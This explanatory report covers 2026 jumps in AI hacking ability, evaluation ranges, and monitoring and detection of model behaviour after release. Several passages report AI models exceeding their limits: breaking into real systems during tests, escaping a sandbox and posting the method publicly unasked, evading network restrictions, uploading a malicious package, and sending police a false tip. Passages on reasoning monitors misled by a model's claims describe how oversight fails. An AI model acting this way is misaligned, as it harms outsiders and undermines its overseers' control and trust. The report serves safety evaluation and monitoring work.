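Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related problem. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The evaluators in these tests didn't know about the connection, whereas AISI knew about the connection in its case and misjudged what the models would do with it. Because the Claude models had been given false information, their behaviour is weaker evidence of a willingness to harm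 real people.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised that, before resuming them, it would restrict internet access, monitor runs in progress, and reconsider the design of the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its testing.

Agents in hacking tests had internet access by default before the incident, but the new policy requires somebody to justify it. AISI already had detailed controls over network connections in its other tests, and it planned to build them into its cyber ranges. The new monitoring is meant to flag or block an action as it happens. In July, the security team noticed the traffic only through its general monitoring, three days after the first action. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*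 (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warning that detection after the fact would not be enough.

AISI also planned extra checks that each task has a solution within the rules, which should remove one of the pressures on the agents. It is now supposed to design its tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. AISI (2026) argues in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

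These measures mainly reduce opportunity. They don't change the models' abilities and, apart from the checks on the tasks, do little about propensity. This is sensible for an evaluator like AISI, which can change its own network but can't retrain Anthropic's model. A company that deploys the same model with internet access has to set up its own safeguards.

The restrictions may also make the tests underestimate what a model can do. Real attackers can use the internet, and an agent that can't download a tool or look up a flaw may fail at something it could otherwise have done. AISI says it wants to keep the tests realistic, and allowing particular connections should affect the results less than cutting the agents off completely. But if a model fails under those controls, the testers will need to check whether the blocked connections caused the failure.

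## Two jumps in hacking ability in 2026

Twice in 2026, new models succeeded at hacking tasks on which earlier models had nearly always failed, and both times people had to revise judgments they had made months before. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned flaws in widely used software into working attacks. In the autumn, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network that AISI had built to be hard to enter.

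### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Early results during training led Anthropic to expect a very capable model. Anthropic had usually let staff use a new model as soon as it passed the checks during training. This time it worried that the model could damage the company's systems, so it held the 24-hour review first. The reviewers ran about a dozen quick checks at the same time. They found no sign that the model had consistent goals of its own, and it refused to help steal its own weights even under pressure. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side-tasks without a monitor noticing. The reviewers recommended going ahead, and staff began using the first version on 24 February.

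Anthropic later worked out why the review had missed the most worrying behaviour, such as taking passwords. The reviewers had not tested long working sessions enough. The worst behaviour was also rare, and a small group working for one day could not produce enough transcripts to show it. The short deadline encouraged them to look for blatant failures. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it. OpenAI describes a similar check that a new model must pass before staff can use it.

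The training transcripts already contained some evidence of hacking skill. Anthropic had software review several hundred thousand of them. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get round network restrictions to download data that made its task easier, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 10% chance of seeing a success. Anthropic noticed related behaviour during training and was concerned, but couldn't tell what it would lead to in real use.

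In a later test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The isolated computer was separate from the system that ran the model, so the test didn't show that the model could copy its own weights and escape from the company.

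Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on real software, the Firefox browser. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox but had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this task into a test with five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes, and Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6. Almost all its successes relied on the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts were much less varied than they seem. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did much better. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the one that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, so a successful attack did not amount to taking over a user's machine.

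On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave selected companies and open-source organisations access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI was finishing a similar model that it also planned to offer only to a small group. Anthropic's main protection against misuse was its choice of partners. It monitored their requests but did not automatically block suspicious ones, because defenders often need to ask for the same things as attackers.

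Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Under that policy, the company had assessed known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research, and judged that catastrophic risk was still low. The company decided how to release the model based on an ability outside that list.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, even though it considered the model its best-behaved so far. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

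Anthropic was less sure of its tests than before. The oversights it discovered late in the evaluation had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and of trusting its monitoring of models' written reasoning too much. Anthropic also corrected an error in Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, where the grader had marked some successful answers as wrong, which can make a model look weaker than it is. After the fix, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic used in every one of ten attempts, so the test could no longer measure improvement.

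### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, only six more than the next best model, Opus 4.6, which never completed the attack.

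Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure provided little evidence about whether it could attack such equipment.

AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (snapshot). Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The result on The Last Ones is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of those nine by chance about 18% of the time. The successes on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

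Epoch AI identifies the version that finished Cooling Tower as the one Anthropic had given its partners on 7 April. AISI's first results therefore seem to have understated the abilities of the model those partners already had. Better elicitation would not have corrected this, because AISI had a weaker version.

A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about the same level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level challenges, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. AISI first reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so the gap of about three points is too small to show which model was better.

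AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks when someone directed it to and gave it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and planned to build harder ranges to find out.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic had announced a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, and Epoch AI separated the two. To find a flaw, a model might read a large program until it finds a line that mishandles memory. To exploit the flaw, the model has to work out how to use that mistake to do something the program should not allow, such as running an attacker's code. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender can repair a flaw without exploiting it.

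The evidence on exploiting flaws is strong. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of this skill was hard enough for it, but researchers soon published two that were. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of that part in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the same scaffold, although one did so twice with its own scaffold.

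The second test, ExploitGym, has 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The testers had switched off some standard defences, so these numbers would be lower against fully protected software. Anthropic staff wrote the account and ran the Mythos Preview trials, but outside researchers built both tests. The ExploitBench team also checked the results and transcripts.

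It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The organisations using it recorded many more, but they were also searching much harder. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples, though this doesn't show that those models would have found the flaws by searching whole programs. But Opus 4.6 had found the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview later exploited, so earlier models could find some serious flaws.

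The model's reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, included four false alarms alongside the one minor flaw. The lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools the project already used. Those tools had presumably already found the easier flaws, which made this a very hard test. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw.

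Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thought Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. These advantages may come partly from its skill at exploiting them, because a model that can build a working attack can check whether a suspected flaw is real.

A fairer comparison would give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same programs and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws each model finds. The result would help estimate the danger. If attackers could already find plenty of flaws with older models but struggled to exploit them, a model that was much better at exploiting flaws would remove their main obstacle, even if it was no better at finding them.

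### Did Anthropic train the model to hack?

Carlini and colleagues attribute the hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Their explanation does not rule out a few security exercises among the programming tasks in the training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic gave the model a large amount of reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. Hacking suits this kind of training because there is plenty of open-source software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic had also built hacking tests for its safety evaluations, and it could have turned these into training exercises. The model's results fit this explanation too. Sharp gains in a single skill have often come from targeted training, and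 the model improved most in hacking, substantially in programming and less in most other subjects.

This is a suspicion, and its supporters have no inside information. The uneven gains are weak evidence for it, because hacking scores can jump without any special training if a model becomes slightly more reliable at each step of a long attack. But gentic.news reports that AISI has also warned of hacking ability emerging from general progress in AI. GPT-5.5's similar results shortly afterwards fit that explanation, but they would also fit if both companies had trained their models to hack.

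Anthropic could largely settle the question by showing outside reviewers a full list of its reinforcement learning tasks and the share that involved finding, reproducing or exploiting security flaws. Its description of the training mentions public, private and synthetic data and "substantial post-training", but lists no such tasks. The reviewers would still have to decide which tasks count, because practice at repairing a flaw teaches some of the same skills as practice at exploiting one.

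The snapshots saved during training could also help. If hacking scores rose in step with programming scores before the model saw any security tasks, general improvement would be the better explanation, whereas a sharp rise when those tasks began would suggest direct training. The clearest test would be to repeat the later training without the security tasks and compare the two models. That would be expensive for a model of this size, but researchers could try it on a smaller open-weight model.

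The transcripts also suggest that the model could have learned some hacking by accident. When it got round a network restriction and completed its task more easily, it may have earned a reward. Training would then have reinforced hacking that no exercise was designed to teach. But these successes occurred in only 0.01% of episodes, which seems too rare to explain much of the model's skill.

If hacking ability comes with general programming skill, developers can't avoid it by leaving security exercises out of training, and they should expect it in every strong programming model. If it depends on those exercises, a developer could leave them out, but someone else could add them to a weaker open-weight model without paying to train a huge model from scratch, so the ability might spread sooner. I think general improvement probably explains a good part of the gain, because exploitation has much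 in common with ordinary programming, but the public evidence can't rule out a large contribution from direct training. If that contribution was large, Mythos Preview would still be an example of a capability jump, but not a good one of an untrained capability.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the harder range, Zero Energy. It worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate areas for office work, administration and research, and follows many recommended security practices. AISI's earlier ranges each contained a weak path for the model to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one had no deliberately planted route.

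The models started with a connection to the network but without an account on it. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research area and gave them no further guidance. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |
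| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated technical problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would hardly change the result. Even 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% chance of success per run would do this about one time in 20 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). But the difference between 78% and 100% matters little to an attacker who can try again for a few hundred dollars.

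As well as applying known tools, the successful models formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, designed experiments to test them and wrote their own software, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Both newer models succeeded every time, so only the time and cost showed an improvement, with GPT-6.2 Astra taking little more than a third as long as the other.

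*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the attack easier than a real one might be. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of the Windows defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

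AISI also accidentally made the test easier by misconfiguring the network, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The results therefore don't show whether the models could have carried out the whole attack as AISI had planned it. But if GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network, the mistake can't easily explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded. The mistake therefore weakens the claim about what Astra could do to a real company more than the evidence of a jump between models.

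Separate tests by the security company Irregular also found large gains alongside remaining limits. GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI, because the two organizations may have used different standards for "hardened", and Irregular's targets may not have had an accidental way in. Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored almost the same on avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%. Avoiding detection would matter much more on a network with active defenders, which Zero Energy did not have.

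GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI, so a test that had recently shown Mythos Preview's lead could no longer measure further improvement. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones from its training data. Either way, the perfect score didn't mean that Astra could exploit every browser flaw.

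### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models "High" for hacking, the level below "Critical". OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out this level. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at its launch in November, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both models.

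Zero Energy is good evidence on the second definition, since the models were given only a goal and worked out new methods themselves. It is weaker evidence on the first, which concerns many real systems. The accidental access and the lack of defenders also make it debatable how hardened the target was. But it would be unwise to keep a lower rating for those reasons alone. AISI points out that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, so the test may also have understated how much the models could help an attacker.

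A "Critical" rating describes the model's ability, but the risk to the public also depends on its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to get around its safeguards to obtain hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can rephrase a refused request. If each version had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten succeeded. This is only a rough illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts for suspicious activity. Still, because Astra is more capable than Sol, much more depends on its safeguards.

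The result also affected people who had never used the models. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that their risk calculations had changed. A bank that decided in the summer that its network was safe from criminals without expert skills could later be wrong, even if it changed nothing, because those criminals might gain access to a stronger model.

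Criminals had not yet shown comparable skill in the attacks the NCSC was seeing. A week before AISI published its results, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, notes that these attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. AI made them faster and cheaper without giving typical attackers a new ability. This is some reassurance about the present, but not about what will happen when models like Astra become cheap or their safeguards fail.

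### Two cases from one field

We can't tell from these cases how often a new model brings a jump, because they stand out for being so dramatic. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. To estimate how often jumps happen, researchers would need to run the same tests on every major release, including those that attracted little attention.

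The size of the second jump is also uncertain. A large improvement could explain why one model failed completely and the next succeeded completely, but so could a small one that removed the last obstacle. Step-by-step scores for GPT-5.6 Sol would help show which happened. The origin of Astra's skill is even less clear. The results show what it could do in the range, but not whether OpenAI had trained it for such attacks.

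Other dangerous abilities may not develop in the same way, because hacking gives a model much faster feedback than laboratory work does. A jump in hacking is therefore weak evidence that a similar jump in biology is coming soon, and slow progress in biology would be equally weak evidence that hacking was safe.

Anthropic and AISI were both looking for hacking ability and had people who knew how to test it, so we can't infer much from their success about how often testers miss abilities nobody is looking for. For example, outsiders were the first to report Astra's skill at writing the weights of a neural network.

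## Warning signs from systems in use

Far more people use a model after its release than test it, and they give it problems that no tester thought of. Their requests can reveal abilities and uses that a risk assessment missed. The developer can usually record the requests, the replies and the model's calls to tools, but the results often stay on the user's computer or in their laboratory.

### What a developer can observe

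A newly connected tool is the easiest change to notice, because software can record the connection and flag it for review. Recording connections works less well for general tools. If a bank's chatbot can run any command on a computer, someone can install a hacking program on that computer without connecting a new tool.

Requests can also shift into a new domain. Suppose the bank checks 10,000 requests each week, and the number about chemistry rises from 20 to 50. Chance usually moves a count of 20 by about √20 ≈ 4.5, so a rise of 30 is almost certainly not due to chance. But it might come from one school class discovering a free chatbot, and it wouldn't mean the model had become better at chemistry.

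Success on a task that people thought too hard is much better evidence of a new ability. In programming, the AI developer can often see such a success, because the agent runs the program's tests and the results appear in the transcript. The developer could list the kinds of task that earlier models nearly always failed and look for successes. Success is harder to see in biology, because people who ask for a laboratory protocol rarely come back to say whether it worked.

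Reports from outsiders fill some of the gaps. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes a report, published on 4 September, that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the incident. Such reports can show that something happened, but not reliably how often it happens, because people report what surprises them.

Companies also investigate misuse. Anthropic (2026) described cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The users had worked with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's outputs), involved the stronger Mythos class or its publicly available counterpart, Claude Fable. This is mildly reassuring about the stronger models, but few people had access to them for much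 of that period. Anthropic also selected the most notable cases it had caught, so these cases can't show how common misuse is.

### Grouping conversations

Nobody can read millions of conversations, and users would object to having theirs read. Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, was an early attempt to address both problems. A language model first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and uses these to group the summaries. A language model then names and describes each group, and the system discards groups that come from too few people. Analysts see the descriptions and sizes of the remaining groups without reading the conversations.

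Because nobody has to choose the categories in advance, the method can reveal uses that the developer did not plan for. Clio found groups of people using Claude to interpret dreams or run games of *Dungeons & Dragons*. It also exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but grouping the conversations showed that the accounts used similar prompts. Anthropic later used the same approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people give to Claude.

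The privacy rule makes the method less useful as an early warning. If the system discards any group with fewer than 100 users, analysts won't see a dangerous use that 30 people have discovered until at least 70 more join them. A developer could let a small safety team look at smaller groups, though this would reduce privacy. The summaries also mostly describe what people asked for, so a growing group of requests for hacking help could mean that the model has become good at hacking or that more people are trying.

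### Unfamiliar requests

A domain classifier is a small model that sorts requests by subject. People label several thousand examples as banking, programming, chemistry and so on, and the classifier learns to estimate the probability of each label for a new request. It takes little enough computation to run on every request, but it can only sort requests into the subjects people labeled.

Out-of-distribution detection looks instead for requests unlike those the system has received before. One common method represents each request as a list of numbers, *x*, and measures its distance, *d*, from past requests:

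*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

Here μ is the average of the past requests and Σ describes how they varied. A difference counts for more in directions where past requests hardly varied. The developer might set the alarm at a distance that only 1% of past requests exceeded. If 3% of this week's requests exceed it, the mix of requests has probably changed.

An unfamiliar request doesn't imply a new ability. If a customer asks the bank's chatbot for a soup recipe in Welsh, the request may be unlike anything in the records, even though the model could always have answered it. A new ability can also appear in response to an ordinary request, which the detector won't flag. For example, thousands of programmers ask a model to find the mistake in a program, and an updated model might find a serious flaw that its predecessor would have missed.

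A developer can tell these cases apart by running the same requests on the old model and the new one. If only the new model succeeds, its abilities have changed. If both succeed, the users have changed, which still matters because the original risk assessment may not cover the new users.

### A million conversations

Dangerous conversations are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose 100 conversations out of a million are dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would correctly flag 95 conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000.

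| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, which is less than 1%.

Rates as low as those in this example are not unusual. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, or fewer than 100 in a million. For unauthorised data transfers, the figure was below 0.0002%, or 2 in a million. At that rate, the same detector would produce about two real alarms and 10,000 false ones per million outputs.

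Staged review is usually better than making the detector stricter, which would cause it to miss more of the dangerous conversations. Suppose a slower, more thorough model checks the 10,094 flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly keeps 2% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 86 dangerous conversations and 200 harmless ones, few enough for people to read. However, the two stages together miss about 14 dangerous conversations instead of 5.

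This calculation assumes that the reviewer makes different mistakes from the detector. When Anthropic re-examined the four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, it found an example of how a reviewer can fail. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software is installed from, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later tested its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed this case because Mythos 5 had written that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. A reviewer that saw only the model's actions might have done better here, though it would lose useful evidence in other cases.

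Anthropic looked for more such cases in stages. It first searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four.

The wider search found all four known cases, which is some evidence that it worked. But if the cases were independent, a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The evidence is also weaker because the company already knew what those four looked like.

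Developers can also combine signals from the same account. Suppose 100 out of a million accounts are dangerous, and the original detector checks the first three conversations from each account.

| Conversations flagged | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The first two | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| All three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

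In practice the improvement is smaller because the errors are not independent. Someone who teaches computer security may trigger the detector every day for the same harmless reason, so a different kind of evidence, such as a victim's complaint, adds more than another flag from the same detector.

False alarms also affect users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed some requests about developing advanced language models to a weaker model without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that, after complaints, the company said it would make the switch visible and give API customers a reason. Users who know a filter has caught their request can report mistakes, which helps the developer estimate the false-alarm rate. Telling users also helps attackers learn what sets off the filter, but if the switch is silent, the developer learns much less about the filter's errors.

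### How long it takes to notice

Warning signs are of limited use if nobody reviews them for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than the four break-ins.

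Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form asking for information about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

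The model sent the tip on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police hadn't noticed the tip either, because the notification had gone to spam. They did not investigate it, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The model could already fill in web forms, so this was not a capability jump. It had an opportunity to contact the police, and its instructions left a gap. The case is more useful as evidence about detection. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the action, even though it had chosen the task, run the model and had the record from the first day. A developer will probably take longer to notice a similar action by a customer's agent, because the developer may have only part of the record.

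One of the four break-ins happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The delay in the UK institute's July incident was only three days because security staff were watching live traffic, whereas Anthropic found its cases by going back through records. If a system takes one harmful action a week, a three-day delay will usually allow one such action before anyone knows, and a 72-day delay will allow about ten.

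Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier that Anthropic had already built. If a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay for the behaviour it recognises. But Haiku 4.5 was supposed to have internet access and wasn't trying to escape, so a classifier that works as described probably wouldn't have blocked the police tip.

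Early incident reports are better evidence of what a model did than of why it did it. In July, Anthropic said that the break-ins it had found so far were closer to operational failures and that Claude seemed to have believed its targets were simulated. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

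### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can release a model first to its own staff, then to selected customers, then to the public, and look for problems in real use at each stage. Anthropic gave selected customers access to Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public.

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that this case is a strong reason to rely less on tests before release and more on staged access, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. Its reason is that the most worrying behaviour had appeared only in internal use. It adds that in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Monitoring real use avoids some of that problem, although a model could also suspect that real use is a test.

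How much a stage can reveal depends on its size. If a behaviour occurs independently in one session out of 10,000, the chance of it appearing at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − 0.9999^*n*:

| Sessions | Chance that the behaviour appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

The behaviour also has to appear where the monitors can detect it, and someone has to review the alarm before the next stage begins. A company that takes ten weeks to find a problem can't learn much from a four-week stage.

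Early users may also differ from later ones. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for defence, so their work could show how well the model finds flaws but not how criminals would try to get round its safeguards. Widening access gradually helps, provided the developer is still willing and able to withdraw the model.

### What the US agencies recommend

In October 2026, the US agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and infrastructure protection (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. They say the practices may also apply to organisations that use such agents.

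The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the limits its operator has set. The limits can be implicit, and the action doesn't have to affect an outsider. The guidance separately defines near-misses as events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. Serious incidents are rare, so recording near-misses gives an organisation more to learn from. NSA (2026) gives examples to watch for, including agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data or exploit flaws to enter other systems.

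Two of the ten practices concern detection: monitoring for unexpected activity, and validating and securing the monitors. Anthropic's monitors failed on the Mythos 5 transcript, which is a good argument for validation. An organisation could plant known examples of bad behaviour among its transcripts and count how many the monitor catches. It would need many examples, because a monitor that catches 20 out of 20 could still miss up to 14% of similar cases.

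Other recommendations make detection easier or faster. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to decide in advance which signs count as an incident and how to rate its severity, and to give outsiders a way to report one. They also recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and being able to stop an agent quickly. If the Philadelphia police had seen the false tip and suspected an AI system, a public reporting channel might have helped, though they would first have had to work out whose system it was.

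The definition of an incident leaves out much of what matters for noticing new abilities. If an agent follows its instructions and completes a cyber-range attack that no earlier model could finish, it has broken no limit, so the result does not count as an incident. Neither does an agent helping a criminal who instructed it to. An organisation that followed all ten practices would therefore still need to track unexpected successes and misuse separately.

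### Use that developers cannot see

Noticing these warning signs requires access to records of how people use a model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer doesn't receive the requests, replies or alarms. It also can't see when someone fine-tunes the model or connects it to new tools. The UK's cyber security centre has found that attackers often use cheap open models, so developers have little information about some of the use that matters most.

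Private deployments of closed models can be nearly as hard to observe as open models. A company may run a model inside its own network, or its contract may stop the developer from keeping its conversations. Such arrangements can be justified, for example to protect medical records, but they leave the monitoring to the customer. A hospital or small business may have nobody who could recognise an unusual ability. For both private deployments and open models, the first outside evidence may come from victims, security companies or researchers who find traces on public websites.

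Harm can also come before any warning. An agent can copy a database in seconds, and finding the transcript later doesn't undo that. Someone planning a biological attack might ask a few ordinary-looking questions and do the rest in a laboratory, where the developer can't see it. If a single success would be catastrophic, a developer can't wait to learn from real use whether the model has the ability.

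## What makes a developer or the law require a new assessment

AI companies set out in their safety policies when they will test a model again, and laws in Europe and California have begun to add duties. Most of the triggers for a new assessment concern new models, and fewer concern new tools, new customers or better ways of drawing out what a model can do, although any of these can make an old assessment wrong.

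### From fixed multiples to judgment

The first company policies had numerical triggers. OpenAI's draft of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective training computation doubled. This measure counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold one. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI's rule would have meant six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of fine-tuning and similar improvements, which take little computation.

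In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because such tests might miss new risks or give a warning long before a model was dangerous.

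The current version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. It was the fifth version that year, and it has no trigger based on computation.

### What the companies now promise

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, its policy requires it to publish an analysis whenever it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not define "significantly". In April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. That was an easy case, but a model that was slightly better at most things and much better at one would be harder to classify.

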